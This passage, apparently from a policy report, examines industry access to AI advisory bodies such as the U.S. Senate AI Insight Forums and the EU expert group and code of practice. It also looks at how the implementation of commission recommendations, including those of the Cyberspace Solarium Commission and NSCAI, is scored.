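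| Forum | Companies and trade associations | Unions | Universities | Nonprofits and think tanks | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 19 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| Innovation | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| High-impact uses | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Elections | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Privacy and liability | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Transparency and copyright | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
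| Long-term risks | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| National security | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| All nine | 76 | 16 | 22 | 53 | 7 | 174 |

Industry had about 44 percent of the places overall and 61 percent at the opening forum, which most senators attended. The list has 31 names for that forum and the tracker has 22, apparently because the list includes colleagues who came with the main guests.

Sorting invitees by affiliation involves some judgement and may understate industry's presence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, appears as the chair of a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Michèle Flournoy appears under a think tank, though she also co-founded a consulting firm. At the national security forum, Miller found only two civil society groups, the ACLU and the Brennan Center, alongside the technology and defence companies. The other nonprofit places went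 mostly to people from defence think tanks.

According to the tracker, only two guests attended more than one forum. The senators' list shows at least five: Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Ylli Bajraktari, who runs Schmidt's nonprofit. All but Ballantyne led a company, a trade association or Schmidt's nonprofit.

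### Silent senators and crowded meetings

Senators at the first forum could not question the executives. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained about this, Axios reported, and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* was milder. It said senators should sometimes just listen, but saw limited value in executives' prepared remarks if the aim was to let lawmakers explore the issues.

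The rule mattered because legislators use questions to test claims that suit the speaker. After a public hearing, senators can also hold a company to its answers. In a private session, executives may be franker and senators less afraid of looking uninformed, but outsiders have to rely on what guests choose to report.

The later forums were smaller and looser, with moderators putting questions to guests, who could argue with each other. More than 60 senators came to the first session, but only two besides the hosts came to any part of the forum on long-term risks, and five to the one on national security. Most of the Senate therefore heard the session with the largest share of industry guests and missed the more varied ones.

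Headcounts also don't measure how much each guest got to say. At the forum on high-impact uses, 16 people shared two hours. Several of them told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, had no time to raise her hand again about unfair lending algorithms.

At the forum on long-term risks, Schumer asked each guest for the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was not a neutral observer, since he had signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But if he was right, a different guest list would have given senators a different average answer, even if every guest was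 sincere.

### From the forums to the roadmap

The four senators published the 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. It makes more than 80 recommendations, most of them addressed to Senate committees, and is far more specific about money than about rules. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research "as soon as possible", with emergency funding to close the gap. They asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when to require testing of models before release. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the roadmap uses the word "legislation" 32 times but rarely calls explicitly for guardrails. Young told the Washington Post that the group had been vague where that was necessary to reach agreement.

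Business was pleased with the roadmap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that many of the recommendations matched its own, including a national computing resource for AI researchers, which it had recommended to the Senate the previous September. Civil society groups were mostly disappointed, and more than a dozen contributed to a rival document, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They argued that a process that starts with industry "in the driver's seat" is bound to fail the public. According to Lawfare, Schumer replied that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, not produce legislation.

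The roadmap does include some requests from civil society guests, such as supporting a strong federal privacy law and telling committees to look for gaps in how civil rights law applies to AI. Its preference for innovation also predates the guest list, because Schumer had put innovation at the centre of his plan in June 2023. He may have invited so many executives because he already shared some of their aims, as the information subsidy theory predicts.

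### Where the $32 billion came from

The $32 billion figure is the most specific item in the roadmap and the easiest to trace. After the first forum, Schumer said "one person" had called for $32 billion, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. After the second, he told reporters that participants wanted "at a minimum $32 billion", Axios reported, and he described the near-universal support as revelatory.

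The $32 billion figure was more than two years old. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation* proposed doubling non-defence research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The roadmap credits that commission. Schmidt, its former chair, and Bajraktari, its former executive director, both attended the first forum. Bajraktari also attended the second, on innovation, and Schmidt attended the ninth, on national security, where Schumer directed his first few questions to Schmidt. The published accounts do not identify who mentioned $32 billion at the first forum.

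So the forums passed on a proposal from an earlier commission, partly through people who had led it. The near-unanimity is unsurprising because most guests would benefit from public research money. Universities would receive grants, companies would gain trained staff and customers, and no guest would have to pay. A similar consensus on liability would have been much stronger evidence that the forums had settled a disagreement.

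Congress did not provide the $16 billion that the commission had wanted for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Federal spending on it that year was about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Spending had grown from just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020, but much more slowly than the commission proposed.

Little new law passed either. Axios (2024) reported in December that Schumer and the Speaker of the House had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans abandoned the agreement after the November election. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had blocked several bills, including one to write the government's AI Safety Institute into law. Both parties and industry supported that bill, so corporate backing was not enough to pass it.

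In January 2026 the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted statute in its tracker of selected federal AI bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The forums probably had little to do with the law. Victims' families had been campaigning for it, the roadmap offered no wording to copy, and one of the two lead sponsors, Cruz, opposed much of Schumer's programme. However, the roadmap had supported considering legislation on the subject, and the other lead sponsor, Senator Amy Klobuchar, attended several forums.

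### The European Union's expert group of 2018

The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose 52 people in June 2018 for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, after an open call for applications. A little under half came from companies or trade associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Airbus. Most of the others were academics, and a few came from consumer, digital rights and union organisations. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had been president of Nokia.

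Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, counted only four ethicists among its members. In April 2019 he wrote in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that he and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chairman gently asked whether "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the process ethics washing, although he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

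His account is better evidence of capture than a membership list because it identifies a text, a change and the people who pressed for it. But it is one member's account, and the change did not last in every case. In June 2019 the same group recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibited social scoring by both companies and governments, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The act does not apply to military systems and has no general ban on AI that people cannot control.

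The rest of the group's advice is easier to find in the act. Its guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and most have some counterpart in the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing.

| Requirement of 2019 | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
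| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data; privacy mostly left to existing law |
| Transparency | Logs, and instructions for organisations that use the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; some users must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Documentation, quality management and an assessment before sale |

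The documented link between the group's guidelines and the act is strong. The headings alone would be weak evidence, since almost anyone drafting such a law would mention safety and transparency. But when the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, it explained that the high-risk requirements derived from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The act's introductory text also lists all seven.

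The group had a large advantage over the Senate's guests, because the body that appointed it could propose EU laws and was already planning one. The Commission might have written similar requirements without the group, since other bodies published dozens of sets of AI principles in those years. The group's own contribution may have been turning such principles into a checklist that officials could convert into articles of law. If its industry members hoped that voluntary guidelines would make a law unnecessary, they had less success. It is less certain that the requirements will last, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

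### Access to the drafters of the code of practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the law, so the code's wording matters more than that of most voluntary documents.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Rishi Bommasani, who led the writing of California's report, was a vice-chair of another. Drafting began in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 registered participants could comment in writing on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025.

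Participants did not have equal access to the drafters. Companies that build the models had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission announced these workshops itself, and it had a reason for them, since the companies would have to carry out the code. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They reported that most other participants were confined to large online meetings, where they could do little more than vote for questions they wanted the chairs to answer.

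The drafts moved partly in the direction industry wanted. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The final code lists four risks that these companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

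Other parts of the code stayed stricter than companies wanted. It calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases, which California's legislature had refused to require. Meta declined to sign, saying the code went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. The change on discrimination could be partial capture, or it could reflect the view of several chairs that the code should concentrate on the most severe dangers. The drafts and the record of access do not show which. Comparing the companies' written comments on each draft with the chairs' reasons for each change would give better evidence.

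### What a participant list can show

A lopsided invitation list shows who had the opportunity to influence a body, but Carpenter's standard for capture also requires evidence that the industry moved the advice its way at the public's expense. In the Senate forums, business had access and liked the result, but there is no earlier draft of the roadmap to compare with the final version. Metzinger's account and the successive drafts of the EU code provide some evidence of the kind missing for the Senate forums.

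A balanced list of invitees doesn't rule out capture either. Members can be outvoted or ignored, and an organiser can pick the mildest critic available. Consumer groups were free to attend the Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition, but they walked out because companies would not change their positions. But small groups have sometimes prevailed in state task forces, so counting seats can overstate or understate a group's influence.

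The usual defence of industry's large share is that companies have knowledge that nobody else has. This is partly true for AI. Developers know how they trained a model, what their unpublished tests found and how often customers misuse it. Without them, legislators may write a rule that requires a test nobody can run, and would have to rely on guesses by outsiders who have not seen the systems.

However, the people with the knowledge do not have to write the recommendations. CONTU had no member from a computer company and learned about software from industry witnesses. A body that does want company members can ask them to stand aside on some subjects, as Watson of IBM did in 1966, or require companies to hand over their test results instead of describing them.

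The defence also largely leaves out other kinds of knowledge. At the Senate's workforce forum, Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United could describe how hospitals already used software to override nurses' judgement. A model's developer may never hear about such cases. Organisers who invite companies for knowledge that only companies have also have the same reason to invite nurses, tenants and election officials.

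## Counting how many recommendations were carried out

The most direct way to measure what became of a body's advice is to list its recommendations, grade what the government did about each one, and report the share that were carried out, much as GAO did for the procurement commission in the 1970s. The result depends heavily on the grader's choices, so it is less precise than it looks.

### How the same facts give different scores

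Suppose a state commission on household robots makes ten recommendations. Four ask for studies, three ask agencies to change their procedures, and three would put new safety duties on manufacturers. Two years later the legislature has ordered all four studies, but agencies have finished only two. One agency has changed its procedures and two others have started to. None of the duties on manufacturers has become law.

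| How the grader counts | Score |
|---|---|
| A study counts once the legislature orders it | 5 of 10 (50 percent) |
| A study counts only once an agency finishes it | 3 of 10 (30 percent) |
| As in the first row, with half a point for each procedure an agency has started to change | 6 of 10 (60 percent) |
| As in the first row, with a full point for each of those | 7 of 10 (70 percent) |
| Studies left out | 1 of 6 (17 percent) |
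| Duties on manufacturers only | 0 of 3 |

The commission's former staff would probably report 70 percent, and a consumer group might report zero. If the commission had split each study into two recommendations, the first row would be 9 of 14, or 64 percent, even though the government had done nothing more.

Success rates depend heavily on whether partly implemented recommendations count. The Office of Rep. Seth Moulton's *Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report* (2023) grades the advice of a House task force that Moulton co-chaired. It lists 14 of 55 recommendations as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and 7 as stalled. The success rate is 25 percent, or 87 percent if the middle group counts as implemented. Some scales have no grade for finished work. The European Commission (2026) graded 58 digital policy recommendations on a scale from "no"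 to "significant" progress.

In all of these counts, a recommendation gets full marks even if the government had already decided to do the same thing.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its defence act for fiscal 2019 to develop a strategy for defending against serious cyberattacks. Four of the 14 members sat in Congress, four came from the executive branch and six from outside government. In March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations, and its staff turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft bills.

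The commission also had a reliable way to get its drafts enacted. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators attach many smaller measures to it. Senator Angus King, a co-chair of the commission, sat on the Senate committee that writes the bill. Representative Jim Langevin, another member, chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart, and the commission's executive director had been policy director for the Senate committee. The pandemic also helped because it disrupted lobbying, and staff who needed material for the bill could use text the commission had already written.

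This explanation comes from *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Washington think tank that houses the commission's successor. The interviewees it lists were all commission staff or aides to commission members, so they have an interest in crediting their own methods. But the speed of the result supports their explanation. Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 defence act over President Donald Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, less than ten months after the report came out.

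Sources differ on how many of the recommendations were in that act. The Office of Senator Angus King's *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) puts the number at 26. A month later, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) put it at 25, spread over 27 provisions, while the 2025 memo lists 22 provisions.

The choice of total matters more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020) compared the 25 with the commission's 52 legislative recommendations, which gives 48 percent. It predicted that the commission would soon exceed 31 percent, which it gave as the share of recommendations fully adopted from commissions not prompted by a disaster. But 25 of all 82 recommendations is 30 percent, slightly below that share.

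The 27 provisions also vary greatly in importance. Judging by the commission's summaries, 11 only order a study, report or assessment, four order a plan or strategy, and one extends the life of the commission. The other 11 include some substantial changes. One created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House, which requires Senate confirmation. Another let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian networks, issue subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable systems. CISA has since used that power to contact more than 3,000 organisations.

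Congress ordered some of the studies in place of requirements that the commission had recommended. The commission had wanted to require defence contractors to join a programme for sharing threat intelligence and to have their networks searched for intruders. The act instead required the Pentagon to assess whether such programmes were feasible. The commission still counted both recommendations among those that Congress had "codified into law".

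### The yearly scores

The same act told the commission to review its own record each year. After it closed, some of its leaders and staff carried on the work as CSC 2.0, a project at the foundation. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives the share of the original 82 recommendations at each grade:

| Grade | What it covers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
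| Implemented | A law passed, an executive order issued or other definitive action | 22.0% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | A clear path to approval, or partly in law or policy | 13.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | Under consideration, or signs of progress | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | Not rejected, but no known action | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
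| Significant barriers | No movement likely without a crisis | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The first of these reviews was stricter than the commission's press release. Its 22 percent amounts to 18 recommendations, not 25.

Public statements usually add the top two grades together. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) led with "about 80 percent", of which 48 percent was full implementation. The foundation's memo of October 9, 2025 went further and put the share of recommendations the government had implemented at three-quarters, but later that month the foundation's own project reported 35 percent.

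The 2025 report is also inconsistent. It states that more than three-quarters of 116 recommendations, a total that includes advice from later papers, are implemented or close to it, but its chart shows 42 implemented and 37 close to it, which is 68 percent. CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* reported that the percentages had dropped in every category, which is impossible for shares that add up to 100. The lower grades grew as recommendations fell out of the top one.

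### Statutes and executive action

The top grade treats a statute, an executive order and an agency rule alike, so the score is not the share of recommendations that Congress enacted. News reports sometimes confuse the two, as when MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Congress had implemented about 70 percent of the recommendations.

Some of the commission's biggest successes are statutes. One created the office of the National Cyber Director. Another, passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. Ma counts the recommendation behind the 2022 law as fully implemented, although CISA was still writing the rules in October 2025.

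Other recommendations needed no new law. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 set up the regular review of national risks that the commission wanted. The commission had also asked Congress to amend the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate reporting, to cover cybersecurity. Congress did not, but the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote disclosure rules for listed companies, and Ma also counts these rules as full implementation.

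By late 2025 Congress had not passed the national privacy law, the national data breach notification law or the liability rules for sellers of insecure products that the commission had recommended. Much of what Congress did enact reorganised or instructed the government itself, though the incident reporting law is an important exception. The privacy commission's 1977 recommendations had a similar outcome, even though that commission had no ready-drafted bills and no seat on the defence committees.

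### Why the score fell in 2025

Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the number of fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29, the first decline in five years. Ma attributes the decline mainly to cuts to staff and funding, vacant posts and changed priorities after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The State Department's cyber bureau is the clearest case. The department opened it in 2022, as the commission had advised, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Its first ambassador left on January 20, 2025, and by October the President had not nominated a replacement. Because of the vacancy and cuts to the bureau's staff and funds, Ma moved the recommendation from full to partial implementation, although the statute had not changed. Elsewhere, the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of a centre for analysing cyber threats, and the administration eliminated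 a council that had given companies legal cover to share information with the government.

Executive action can be reversed faster. In his last days in office, President Joe Biden ordered federal contractors to submit proof that they had developed their software securely. Trump removed that requirement in June 2025.

The people who assign these grades also campaign for the recommendations. The 2025 report opens with five requests, among them more money and staff for CISA, and a falling score strengthens the case for them. In earlier years they had the opposite incentive, to show that the commission was working. The fall is still credible, because the report explains what happened to each recommendation and readers can check those events. The report is also rare evidence on whether reforms last, since most counts stop after a year or two. By early December 2026 the project had apparently not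 published a new count.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created this commission in the same defence act as the Solarium commission. Legislators chose 12 of its 15 members and two departments chose the rest. Schmidt chaired it, and the other members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

In *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI explained that it would publish advice every quarter rather than wait for its final report, partly because Congress was writing that year's defence and budget bills. According to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), the commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the defence act that became law at the start of 2021. All 19 must have come from this interim advice, because the 756-page final report, with its own draft bills and executive orders, came out in March 2021.

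Unlike the Solarium figures, the number 19 is given without a total, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter summary of the WIRED article, wrongly says the commission's recommendations appeared in "over 190 laws", although further down it gives the correct figure of 19 recommendations in one act.

Most of the measures these accounts describe are instructions to the government. One made the director of the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defence, and another required the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies. Others covered testing recruits' computational thinking and training personnel officers to hire AI specialists. The commission knew that some of its recommendations would be easier to carry out than others. After the final report, Defense Daily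 quoted its executive director, Bajraktari, as hoping to see "some of the low-hanging fruit recommendations" carried out within six months. A simple count gives training personnel officers the same weight as the $32 billion a year for research, which Congress never came close to providing.

Langevin and Representative Elise Stefanik, who had led the effort to create the commission, put some of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 act and planned to add more the next year, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. This fits the information subsidy theory.

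The fiscal 2022 defence act also required the secretary of defence to tell Congress whether he intended to carry out each of the final report's recommendations to the Pentagon, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. Outsiders could use these answers for a count, but it would rely on the Pentagon's assessment of itself and leave out advice to anyone else.

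A high score does not necessarily mean that the public benefited. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted" and that its advice could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Bajraktari replied that most members did not come from the industry. The members from Google and Microsoft abstained from two chapters because of possible conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that the commission leaned towards deploying AI rather than constraining it. If he was right, the number of adopted recommendations would partly measure what the industry obtained.

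### British select committees

Researchers at University College London avoided several of these problems in a study of House of Commons select committees, the standing groups of MPs who scrutinise government departments. They followed seven committees from 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in parliament and government. The researchers did the grading themselves instead of leaving it to the committees, and they separated large requests from small ones.

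The government accepted about 40 percent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share, according to the Nuffield Foundation (2011), which funded the study. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for significant changes in policy, about a third of which succeeded. The rate for significant changes is more useful than the overall rate because around 40 percent of all recommendations asked only for a small change or for existing policy to continue, and a minister can continue a policy without doing anything.

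These results don't transfer directly to expert commissions, because select committees are permanent and consist of legislators, and many of their requests need only a minister's decision, not a statute. We also can't tell from the study how many of the successful changes ministers would have made anyway. Still, a third is well above zero, even though many people believed governments routinely ignored these committees' reports.

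In interviews, officials also described a kind of influence that counting recommendations misses. They often asked how a decision would look if a committee exposed it, and changed policy accordingly. The researchers called this "generating fear" and thought it might be the committees' main effect. For example, a department might drop a risky computer contract because it expects hard questions from MPs. With no inquiry or recommendation, the committee's score would stay the same.

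A temporary commission probably inspires less fear, because officials can wait for it to close. But an adviser to the Solarium commission described something similar, saying that the members from the executive branch took part because they knew Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked. If officials changed their plans during those meetings, the changes may never have appeared among the 82 recommendations.

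## Comparing many commissions statistically

Finding out which kinds of commission succeed, and how often, requires scoring many commissions by the same rules. Jordan Tama did this for national security, where Congress or the executive branch appoints a new commission nearly every year.

### How Tama scored 51 commissions

Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, analysed all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary bodies that had at least one private citizen as a member and only the power to advise. He left out the base closure commissions because the President and Congress had to accept or reject their lists unchanged, which gave them more than advisory power. Because he included every body that met the definition, famous successes are not over-represented.

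He measured influence in two ways. First, he identified each report's most emphasised recommendations and checked whether the government adopted them fully, partly or not at all within two years. Second, he asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He interviewed 209 people. The median score was 2.95. The lowest, 1.33, went to a commission that reported on women in the armed forces in 1992, and the highest, 4.61, went to the 9/11 Commission.

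Tama later extended the data to 55 commissions. In January 2019 he and a co-author summarised the results for the new commission on AI and national security. Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, give these shares of key recommendations:

| Outcome within two years | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56 percent | 31 percent |
| Partly adopted | 15 percent | 17 percent |
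| Not adopted | 29 percent | 52 percent |

They classed the AI commission as an agenda commission and told its members to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations. That is better than the reputation of commissions would suggest. An older study cited by Tama found that the government acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions. But that study counted commissions, not recommendations, so a commission with one success and 30 failures counted the same as one with 31 successes.

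As he had predicted, Tama also found that commissions from the executive branch had more influence than those from Congress, and that commissions with narrow mandates had more influence than those with broad ones. Congress nevertheless created 29 of the 45 national security commissions formed between 1993 and 2011. Tama concluded that members' political credibility mattered more than their specialised knowledge. More than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, so a unanimous report is not unusual.

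The Foundation for Defense of Democracies presents the Solarium commission on cybersecurity as an exception to Tama's pattern, because the government fully or partly implemented 58 percent of its recommendations within two years. Tama's equivalent average for agenda commissions is 48 percent. Counting only full implementation, the Solarium commission scored 30.5 percent in 2022, almost exactly the average. The comparison is rough, because Tama scored only the most prominent recommendations and the Solarium reviewers scored all 82.

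### Weak points in the scores

Each commission's impact rating rests on two to 20 interviews, with a median of six. In Holsti and colleagues, the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson pointed out that a commission on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, above the median, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, scored 2.78, but Johnson thought it had done more lasting good through quiet changes inside the agencies. He had worked for that commission, so he was not a neutral judge, but the example shows that the two measures can differ widely. Tama replied that officials who rate a commission surely consider its behind-the-scenes influence.

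The two-year limit also affects which commissions count as successes. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security 22 months after Hart and Rudman's commission proposed something like it, just inside the limit. If the September 11 attacks had come six months later, the same advice would probably have counted as a failure. Barack Obama based his plan for ending the Iraq war on the Iraq Study Group's December 2006 report, but he took office in 2009, after the limit had passed.

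Tama (2013) published the data in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*, so other researchers can try different rules, but they will still have only 55 commissions. Recommendations from one commission also tend to succeed or fail together, because Congress may pass several in one act, so the sample contains less information than the number of recommendations suggests.

### When leaders choose which events get a commission

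The gap between 56 and 31 percent is good evidence that a crisis helps, but it cannot show whether a commission adds anything to the effect of a crisis, because Tama's data set contains no crises without a commission.

Even a data set with both kinds of crisis could mislead. Suppose a country has 100 scandals, 50 severe and 50 mild. A new law follows 60 percent of the severe ones and 20 percent of the mild ones, and commissions make no difference. Leaders appoint a commission after half the scandals.

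| Leaders' habit | Laws after the 50 scandals with a commission | Laws after the 50 without one |
|---|---|---|
| They appoint one after 40 severe and 10 mild scandals | 26 | 14 |
| They appoint one after 10 severe and 40 mild scandals | 14 | 26 |

The first habit makes commissions seem to almost double the chance of a law, and the second makes them seem to halve it. A researcher who could measure severity would remove this false effect by comparing scandals of similar severity. But severity is hard to measure, and Tama's variable records only whether there was a disaster or scandal.

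The second habit is plausible. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) compares commission appointments in Chile from 1990 to 2022 with an index of critical events built from worldwide news records. Governments appointed more commissions when the president was unpopular and critical events were frequent, but fewer when the events were severe or sustained. The paper's explanation is that such events make it too risky to hand authority to experts. If American leaders behave the same way, a simple comparison would understate what commissions achieve.

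Leaders can also fail to appoint a commission. Days after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, Tama argued in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that the circumstances made a commission more likely to make a difference. The House passed a bill to create one, but Senate Republicans blocked it that May. A sample of commissions leaves out crises like this one, where the parties were too divided to agree on who should investigate, so it probably overstates how often a crisis and a commission together could produce reform.

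The higher adoption rates of executive sponsors are similarly weak evidence that commissions change policy. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, opposed keeping American troops in Lebanon. According to a reviewer of Tama's book, he sponsored the commission on the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks there to advance reforms he already favoured. Its report strengthened his position and hastened the withdrawal. Sponsors who want a change and have the power to make it will have high adoption rates whether or not their commissions persuade anyone.

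Tama knew that statistics could not settle whether commissions cause reform, so he used case studies of eight terrorism commissions. His best evidence is the statements of officials who had opposed a change, such as those at the FBI, rather than the regressions.

### State task forces on autism insurance

American states offer a better comparison, because some appoint a task force on a subject and others don't. *“Blue Ribbon” Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2015) uses this difference to study laws that make private health insurers pay for autism therapy. Indiana passed the first such law in 2001, and 23 other states followed between 2008 and 2013. Insurers opposed the laws because the therapy is expensive. They gave about $42 million to state candidates between 2001 and 2010.

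The study covers 2001 to 2010 and follows three steps: whether a state created a task force, whether the task force recommended a mandate, and whether the state enacted one. Ritchey (2015), in *State “Blue Ribbon” commissions can help small interest groups*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Where insurers or advocates were stronger | Where they were weaker |
|---|---|---|
| State created a task force | 20 percent of states where insurers gave most to candidates | 50 percent of states where insurers were weakest |
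| Task force recommended a mandate | 45 percent of task forces in states with many autism groups | None in states with few |

A recommendation raised the likelihood of a mandate by 120 percent. A state with a 10 percent chance of passing the mandate without a recommendation would have had a 22 percent chance with one. When the statistical model included the recommendation, neither insurers nor autism groups had any direct influence on whether the legislature acted.

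Ritchey interprets this as a way for small groups to beat a large industry. Advocates who could not match the insurers' donations could make their case to a task force, whose advice then influenced legislators. That contradicts the simple version of capture, in which an expert body only gives an industry another way to get what it wants.

But insurers apparently kept many states from creating task forces, and no task force recommended a mandate in a state where insurers had given generously. The advocacy groups therefore succeeded where the industry was already weaker. The advocates also had some power, because a vice chairman of General Electric had founded Autism Speaks, one of the two main groups.

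The 120 percent figure may also reflect selection. A state with many autism groups and weak insurers was more likely to get a favourable task force and might have been more likely to pass the law anyway. Accounting for donations and groups removes part of this problem, but not the effect of factors such as a governor's personal interest. The lack of direct influence could mean that the groups worked through the task forces, or that a recommendation was simply a sign that a state was ready to act. Ritchey notes that most state task forces disappear from view once they are formed, and that autism may be an isolated case.

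### Newer research outside the United States

Nordic governments routinely use commissions to prepare laws, so they produce far more cases. Holmgren and Dahlström (2024) assembled data on how Swedish governments prepared bills between 1975 and 2022, including whether ministers first appointed a commission of inquiry. They study how ministers deal with parliament, but researchers could use similar data to compare bills prepared with and without a commission.

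Christensen and Hesstvedt ask whether left-wing and right-wing governments in the Nordic countries act on advice from commissions that the other side appointed. This avoids the problem of sponsors like Weinberger, because the sponsor's wishes can't explain why a new government carries out advice from a commission that its opponents chose.

The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* describes a study of the British government's responses to the Climate Change Committee, a permanent advisory body. The government was more likely to respond well to recommendations that repeated earlier ones and avoided numerical targets. A temporary commission cannot repeat its advice for years. Vaguer advice is also easier to accept, so a high acceptance rate may partly reflect undemanding recommendations.

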